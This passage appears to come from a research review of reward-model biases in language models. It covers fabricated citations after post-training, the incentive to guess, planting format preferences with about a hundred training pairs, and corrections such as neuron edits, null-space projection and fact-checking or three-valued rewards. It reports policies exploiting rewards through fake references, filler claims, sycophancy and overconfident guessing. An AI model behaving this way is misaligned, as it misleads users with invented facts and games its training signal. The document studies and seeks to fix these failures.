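Asking for citations thus had an effect 47.8 points larger in post-trained models than in base models. The need for a longer answer doesn't explain this, because post-trained models fabricated citations 28 points less often when Naboulsi asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources than when he asked for citations. Adding three more models reduced the difference between post-trained and base models to 41.5 points. One of the three, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations, as post-trained models did.

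Naboulsi's main prediction was that post-training would raise fabrication most on obscure questions, where an honest answer is hard and a fake reference is an easy alternative, but the rise was about as steep on questions about well-known sources. With the original twelve models, the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction.

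This failure is evidence against the idea that the policy fabricates selectively when it is stuck. It is weaker evidence against reward hacking in general, because a reward for citing more would favour citations on every kind of question.

Naboulsi tested whether a crude reward would favour such answers by building a scorer that used only surface features of the citations: their number, whether the format was standard, and whether the authors and venues looked plausible. It preferred OLMo 2's final release to its base model in 86% of all pairs but in 52% of pairs with equal numbers of citations, so the preference came mostly from citation count. No developer trained these models on that scorer, and real reward models may not treat citations the same way. In the SciArena comparisons described earlier, Skywork-Critic-70B penalised extra citations when their diversity stayed the same.

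Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models may instead be better at following instructions. A model that complies with a request for sources but cannot look them up will produce fake ones without exploiting any reward. The exact rates are also uncertain. On a sample Naboulsi labelled by hand, the checking procedure caught about 78% of the fabricated citations, and about 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated.

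### Guessing as a rival explanation

A model might also fabricate because guessing raises test scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces fabrication to pretraining, before any reward model is involved. Some facts, such as the birthday of a little-known person, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that a well-calibrated base model will give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

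Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but common tests discourage this. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing never scores worse on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model the scoring rule. With a penalty of 9 points, a guess has an expected score of p − 9 × (1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

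*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this account and the one based on reward models as complementary. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines them, arguing that reward models inherit people's preference for confident answers and so score a plausible fabrication above an admission of ignorance. Fein and colleagues measured a penalty for hedging, which supports the claim that reward models favor confident answers.

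The two accounts do differ on questions that have no answer. If an event never happened, an invented quotation about it scores 0 on a right-or-wrong test, and "I don't know" scores at least 0, so the test doesn't directly reward invention. Skywork-V2-8B, however, gives invented details a higher reward on exactly these questions. A policy that has learned to guess on other questions might still guess on these, particularly if it can't distinguish questions that have answers from those that don't.

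Guessing also fails to explain why the shopping assistant claimed a feature was present when it had information that the feature was absent. The reward for pleasing the user explains that result much better. Guessing is a stronger explanation for fake citations, because a model that can't look up a reference is uncertain about it. But neither account directly explains why most of the increase came with SFT. Imitating answers full of references may teach a model to supply references without teaching it which ones exist. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on facts new to a model can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later.

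Preference training can also improve accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF and DPO have reduced some kinds of falsehood, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. People can often recognise these as false, so their comparisons contain a useful signal. They are much less likely to notice that a court case or quotation is invented.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing only the reward. They would train the same starting policy against two versions of a reward model, one corrected so that it no longer gives higher scores to invented details, and then count the inventions in each policy's answers to questions about events that never happened. Wen and colleagues' control run comes closest, but it replaced the whole reward with a correctness check and measured how often people were fooled, without counting fabrications.

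## Where do these preferences come from, and what removes them?

The simplest explanation for a reward model's preferences is that its training data favoured the same features. In the sample of Skywork comparisons described earlier, when only one response had a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a smaller imbalance for jargon, with annotators choosing the only response that used it 54.4% of the time.

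Even a small imbalance can produce a one-sided preference. Suppose a reward model learns the jargon figure exactly and treats jargon as unrelated to everything else in the response. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it adds

log(0.544 / 0.456) = 0.18

points for jargon. In a counterfactual pair, where nothing else differs, those 0.18 points make the version with jargon win every time, although people would choose it only slightly more often than not. For lists the bonus would be 0.64.

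This exaggeration may explain part of the gap between reward models and people, but it can't explain all of it. For each of their five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues correlated the difference between the two responses in a counterfactual pair with which response won. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. Exaggeration would turn a slight preference into a strong one, but here the reward model favored features that people slightly disliked.

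Another likely reason is that a reward model learns from something like the naive comparison. In ordinary data, technical terms often appear in knowledgeable answers, and annotators may have chosen those answers for their knowledge. The counterfactual pairs add the terms without the knowledge, and people's liking for jargon was weaker on those pairs than in the training sample. But for length, flattery and vagueness, the human correlations were about the same in both, so a simple imbalance in the data doesn't seem to explain those preferences.

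### A hundred examples are enough

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of training data directly by planting a preference. They started with 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, after deleting every one that contained bold text or lists. Then they added pairs in which the two responses differed only in format and the formatted one had the "better" label. They planted bold and lists in separate runs, trained a reward model each time, and measured how often it preferred the formatted version of a new response:

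| Planted pairs | Share of the data | Win rate of bold (%) | Win rate of lists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | not reported | 79.5 |

Planting about 100 pairs in the training data raised the win rate of lists by 20 points. The training loss helps explain why so few were enough. The responses in an ordinary comparison differ in hundreds of ways, and the model can lower its loss by rewarding any of them, but in a planted pair it can do so only by rewarding the format.

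The researchers had also deleted every other comparison with a list, so the 100 planted pairs, 0.14% of the data, were the only ones that contained lists. In a normal dataset, thousands of other comparisons would contain lists, and some would favour the response without one. The experiment is therefore a better guide to rare features than to common ones.

After every example with bold text was deleted from its training data, the reward model still preferred bold in 57.5% of pairs, slightly more than chance would explain. Some of that preference may come from the chat model it started from, which often used bold. Zhang and colleagues add that filtering removes a substantial part of the data and leaves a weaker reward model.

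### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training data instead of deleting it, using a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They looked for training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, while the chosen response stayed the same. Each new pair for vagueness therefore gives the reward model an example of a vague response losing. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena so that the new data would not differ too much from the old, and trained the existing reward models further on the result.

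The average miscalibration rate, which is how often the models disagree with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The overall improvement hides large differences between features:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) |
|---|---|
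| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The method worked best where people clearly disliked the feature. It made things worse for lists, which people often wanted, and for flattery, which the reward models already chose slightly less often than people did. This is to be expected, because the response with the added feature always loses in the new pairs. The reward model therefore gets evidence that lists are bad but none about when they are useful. Adding pairs in which a list rightly wins would supply that evidence, but someone would have to decide when a list should win.

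### Format features in the early layers

Retraining takes data and computing power, so other researchers edit the trained reward model instead. A reward model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in FsfairX), and each layer turns the numbers from the previous one into new numbers. If a few of those numbers track formatting, researchers may be able to switch them off.

Shinoda and colleagues measured five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of words that the response has in common with the prompt. They searched for neurons (individual numbers inside a layer) whose values rose or fell with each feature. Then they fixed each of these neurons at its median value, so that it stayed the same for every response. They edited about 21,000 neurons in GRM-gemma2-2B (1.7% of the total) and about 1,900 in FsfairX (less than 0.1%). Most of these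 neurons were in early layers.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using ready-made sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into features. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses in Markdown and a plain-text copy of each, then ran both versions through reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for features that were reliably more active for the Markdown version and set the ten best candidates to zero. One of the ten responds to the asterisks that mark bold text. Most of the top 100 candidates were in layers 1 to 3. The search covered only layers 0 to 9, because the autoencoders reconstructed later layers badly, so it can't show on its own that later layers have few such features, though Shinoda and colleagues' result makes this more plausible.

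Early layers are a natural place to detect formatting such as asterisks, and any model that reads Markdown has to detect bold text whether or not it rewards it. Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in one reward model and removed them from five others. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose in all five, but the side effects varied. In one of them, Tulu, accuracy fell by 37.7 points on easy pairs, where the right answer is the more elaborate one. The models seem to share the features but use them differently, so the location of a format feature does little to explain why a reward model came to prefer that format.

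RM-Bench shows how several edits compare (accuracy in percent):

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, unedited | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Length trend fitted and subtracted | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Neurons fixed at their medians | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Skywork (2024), unedited | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 70.3 |
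| Average Markdown difference subtracted | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 | 52.1 |
| Ten autoencoder features set to zero | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 | 71.5 |

Subtracting the fitted length trend raised FsfairX's hard accuracy by 30 points and lowered its easy accuracy by 29, so the model went from favouring elaborate answers to favouring plain ones. Subtracting the average difference between internal representations of Markdown and plain text did even more damage, lowering accuracy to near chance when both answers had the same style. This means the subtraction had also removed information about content.

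Fixing neurons avoided this trade-off in FsfairX mostly because it had very little effect. Accuracy when the better response was shorter rose from 77.9% to 78.0% on RewardBench, and hard accuracy on RM-Bench fell slightly. The method worked better with GRM-gemma2-2B, where hard accuracy rose by 1.9 points and easy accuracy fell by 0.5. Chat models trained with DPO on the edited reward models' choices also won somewhat more comparisons in most cases, though their responses were about as long as before.

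The autoencoder edit is the most convincing of the internal ones. Across six reward models, it raised hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points, lowered easy accuracy by 5.1, and lowered accuracy on pairs with matching styles by about 1. Some of the loss on easy pairs is acceptable, since picking the right answer because of its headings shouldn't count as accuracy. But the edited Skywork model still scored 27 points higher on easy pairs than on hard ones.

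### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues edit only the last step of the calculation. By then the reward model has summarised the whole conversation in one long list of numbers, h. The final layer multiplies each of them by a weight and adds them up:

reward = w · h + b

where w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the dot stands for multiplying two lists item by item and summing. To find the direction that corresponds to padding, they collect h for padded and concise versions of the same correct answers, subtract the averages, and scale the result to length 1:

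p = (average h when padded − average h when concise) / length of that difference

They then remove that direction from every new response, which is called null-space projection:

corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

The term p · h measures how far the response points in the padding direction. With α = 1, the correction completely removes the component in that direction.

A toy example with two numbers shows what this does. Let w be (1, 1) and b be 0. A correct, concise answer has h = (3, 1), so its reward is 4. A wrong, padded answer has h = (2, 3) and a reward of 5. Here are the rewards after the correction, for two possible padding directions:

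| | Correct, concise | Wrong, padded | Lead of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| After, p = (0, 1) | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| After, p = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | −0.04 | +0.40 |

If padding affects only the second number, the projection leaves the first number, which tracks correctness, unchanged, and the correct answer scores 1 point higher. If the padding direction also overlaps with the first number, the projection removes some of the correctness signal, and the lead shrinks to 0.40.

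The method worked well for length. On the school mathematics problems, it narrowed the gap between padded and concise correct answers, both in the older model that rewarded padding and in the newer ones that penalised it. When each model picked the best of 64 new solutions, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also improved how the models treated hedging. After the correction, every model still preferred a direct answer when it had ranked the answers correctly, and preferred a hedged one when it had not. In three of the five models, the correction also significantly reduced the variation due to an answer's position in a list of options.

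The removal strength α has to be chosen carefully, because the effect of removal differs between models. The confidence label that Skywork-V2-8B preferred had a correlation of 0.35 with whether the model was right. Complete removal of the confidence directions lowered the correlation to 0.13, while half removal left it unchanged. For the Skywork-V2 model built on Qwen3 8B, complete removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39.

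General accuracy survived. These are the average RewardBench 2 scores of the five models:

| Correction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1 |
| Length | 69.3 |
| Position | 69.3 |
| Hedging | 70.1 |
| All three | 69.3 |

The formal test checked only whether each correction lowered the score by less than 5 points. That limit is generous, since about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. The measured loss of at most 0.8 points is more reassuring than the test.

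The method did not fix reward models' preference for agreeing with the user. A good reward model should favour the user's suggestion when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses, as in the toy example with the overlapping direction.

They put a preference for the writing style of particular language models in the same class. To measure it, they compared each response's probability under one language model with its probability under a panel of others, and correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A reward model may therefore favour text that resembles the writing of the models that produced its training data.

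### Choosing the edit for the task

*BiasReducer* describes a closely related method that changes the weights w and leaves h alone:

new w = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

Here C is the direction in which h varies with an attribute, and λ sets the strength of the edit. If C points the same way as p and λ equals α, the edit gives exactly the same rewards as null-space projection. This method differs in how the researchers choose the direction and strength. They learn directions for attributes such as length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. For each attribute, they pick the strength that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, they rank the edits by how strongly the rewards depend on each attribute there, and combine several of the top ones.

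Averaged over five reward models, this edit raised accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. The better of two retraining methods gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points on the same tests. But in all three tests the worse response is usually the more polished one, so an edit that only penalised polish would also do well. The limit on lost accuracy partly guards against this, but RM-Bench's easy pairs would be a stricter check.

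The researchers also trained two small chat models on the rewards of RM-Mistral-7B before and after editing. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the results:

| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Needless verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
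| Trained on the original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Trained on the edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Trained on the original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Trained on the edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The original reward made both policies wordier, and the edit largely or completely prevented that without lowering quality. Sycophancy also fell. The apparent conflict with the failure of null-space projection may not be real, because the grades don't show whether the policies also stopped agreeing with users who were right.

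### Triple spaces remain unexplained

Nobody has established why Skywork-V2-8B prefers triple spaces on some topics. The planting experiment makes it plausible that a few hundred training pairs set the reward for odd spacing, if they happened to have it in the better response and almost no other pairs had it. Those pairs could have come from a single source with a formatting fault, which might also explain why the effect depends on the topic. The training data is unreleased, so outsiders can't check. It's also possible that no training pair had triple spaces and the reward model is extrapolating.

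Comparing reward models that Skywork trained the same way from different base models would help separate these explanations. If the Qwen3-based models showed the same pattern across the 20 topics as the Llama-based one, the shared data would be the more likely source.

The preference is also hard to remove because it depends on the topic. Suppose researchers computed a single direction p for triple spaces from all 20 topics. Because the final layer is linear, the average change in h produces the average change in reward, which is only 0.07. By the projection formula, the correction would then lower the bonus for triple spaces by 0.07 points on average, and it would probably leave the +2.37 for conspiracy theories and the −3.68 for workplace emails almost unchanged. Researchers would need a separate direction for each topic, or for each group of topics with similar effects.

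### When one correction creates another problem

Correcting one preference can also strengthen another. In an early example, another team retrained FsfairX on data designed to remove several biases. The resulting model, OffsetBias, had a weaker preference for bold, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its preference for lists grew, from a win rate of 68.5% to 84%.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied what happens when a policy trains on a corrected reward. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the scores of Skywork-V2-8B, minus a penalty for length:

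corrected reward = reward − λ × number of tokens / 100

They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8). As λ rose from 0 to 8, the trained policies changed as follows:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
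| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered freely | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the policy more confident, less accurate on trivia questions, and worse at signalling which of its answers were right. Accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU benchmark did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed the same as before training, so the penalty caused both changes.

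The roughly nine tokens in "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lower the reward by 0.72 points at λ = 8. Skywork-V2-8B already gives hedged answers lower rewards, so removing the hedge raises the reward for two reasons. The researchers set β to 0.02, and under the formula for the ideal policy, a gap of 0.72 would be enough to eliminate hedges almost completely.

Hedging can't easily explain the lower accuracy, though, because it doesn't change whether an answer is correct. The policy may also have dropped reasoning or background facts that helped it reach the right answer. In that case, cutting too much text caused part of the drop in accuracy, and would have done so even if confidence had stayed the same. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens is also severe for a reward model whose known biases are mostly worth 1 to 3 points.

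Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible outcomes of a correction by its effect on true quality and on other unwanted features:

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Other unwanted features change |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

No test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. The proof of this keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same, and changes only the language model that developers train. Four suitable choices of language model produce the four outcomes, but the test scores are identical each time because they don't depend on which language model will be trained. RewardBench 2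 and RM-Bench are tests of this kind, so even a perfect result on them can't show that a correction is safe to train on.

A re-test of a published length correction shows this problem. Like the method that reversed FsfairX's preference in the earlier table, the correction fits the overall trend between length and reward and subtracts it. Across all prompts pooled together, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the correction left all four of the newer reward models favouring shorter responses on general requests, three of them with a stronger length bias than before. For one model, accuracy on mathematics fell by 3.6 points. The re-test also included null-space projection, which still improved results for four of the five reward models. Three of the researchers who ran the re-test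 had helped to develop that method.

Confirming that a correction worked requires training a policy, or at least running best-of-N, and then measuring both true quality and several features that the correction was not supposed to affect. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 correction studies they surveyed reported enough to confirm a success. The policy results in *BiasReducer* come closer because they cover quality, verbosity and sycophancy, but they would also need to cover confidence and factual accuracy.

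### Checking facts during training

None of these corrections lets a reward model check a fact. A scalar reward model does not look anything up, so it can penalise an invented quotation only if something in the text or its training indicates that the quotation is false. Removing a preference for specific detail would not solve this, because it would also lower the reward for true details.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, replace the reward model with a procedure that searches the web. A language model splits a response into separate factual claims, and another call checks each claim against search results. If T is the number of claims and F the number with support, the reward is

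F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the response to a reference response, otherwise 0)

Responses in the wrong format get −1. Each term is included because the policy can exploit the others. Rewarding only the share of supported claims led the policy to write short answers, since it is easier to get one safe fact right than fifty. So the second term rewards the number of supported claims, with diminishing returns. But a policy can score well on both terms by stating facts about something else. Asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. The third term is meant to prevent this.

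Suppose one answer about Wildes stays on the subject and makes 8 claims, of which 6 have support. Another makes 30 claims, mostly about immigration law, and 28 have support. With λ = 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the rewards are:

| | On the subject | Mostly immigration law |
|---|---|---|
| Supported share, F / (T + 1) | 6 / 9 = 0.67 | 28 / 31 = 0.90 |
| Detail, 0.1 × log(1 + F) | 0.19 | 0.34 |
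| Total without the judge | 0.86 | 1.24 |
| Judge prefers it to the reference | yes | no |
| Total | 0.86 + μ | 1.24 |

The useful answer scores higher only if the weight μ is above 0.38. If the weight were lower, or if the judge also preferred the lecture on immigration law, training would favour the lecture.

Chen and colleagues cut fact-checking time from about two minutes per response to under five seconds, which made it practical during training. On six sets of questions requiring long answers, the share of supported claims rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims by 23%. A judge still preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than half the time.

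### True claims that answer nothing

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce this result and those of four other methods. When they trained every method from the same starting model, none substantially improved on that model in their common tests. They could run only a tenth of the original training for Chen and colleagues' method, and the reward stayed flat throughout, so their failure to find the gain is weak evidence against the method.

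Their analysis of the reward is more informative. They counted filler claims, which are true but don't address the question, in biographies written by the trained model. The reward rose with the number of filler claims because the share of supported claims affected it much more than the judge did. The third term therefore did not prevent the exploit it was meant to prevent. The released settings also set λ to zero, but adding supported claims still raises the reward. One supported claim out of one earns 1 / 2 = 0.5, and ten out of ten earn 10 / 11 = 0.91.

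It is less clear that the policy learned to exploit this. About 36% of its biographies contained filler, but the share ranged from 36% to 46% among the methods that produced long answers. This reward evidently did not make filler unusually common, at least in the short training run Amatya and colleagues had the resources for.

The fact-checker makes mistakes too. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A policy trained on its verdicts may learn to avoid true facts that are hard to find online.

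The formula has another gap for questions about made-up events. If no claim has support, F is 0 and the first two terms are both 0, whatever T is. On those terms, a response that invents five details about an event that never happened scores the same as an honest refusal. Only the judge's score can differ, and the judge may give a higher score to the response that seems to answer the question.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, are consistent with this worry. After training with Chen and colleagues' method, the share of questions the model declined to answer fell from 81% to 41%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from about 15% to about 53%. Much of that change may come from the supervised training that precedes the reinforcement learning. Amatya and colleagues found that this supervised training accounted for almost all of the differences in accuracy.

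### Giving refusals a score of their own

*TruthRL* describes a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting ignorance, and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose GRPO samples two responses to a question, and one admits ignorance while the other makes something up. If everything except a correct answer gets −1, both responses score the average and the policy learns nothing from them. Under the three-value reward, they get 0 and −1, for an average of −0.5, so training reinforces the admission and discourages the made-up answer. Guessing has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

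These are average results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four sets of factual questions, without access to documents. The last column is what remains after the other two:

| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | 21.5 |
| Two-valued reward (+1, −1) | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Three-valued reward (+1, 0, −1) | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

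The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers and the most wrong ones, because the policy stopped declining to answer. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered correct ones by about one per hundred questions. When the model could consult retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and correct ones rose from 37.7% to 44.4%.

Giving refusals more credit can make a model refuse too often. KnowRL, another method Amatya and colleagues tested, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the guess has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. With the released learning rate, or without a preliminary stage of supervised training, the policy ended up refusing nearly everything.

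The three-valued reward only works for questions with known answers, so it can't replace a reward model for essays or advice. But it would work well for questions about made-up events, because whoever invents the event knows that any confident account of it is wrong.
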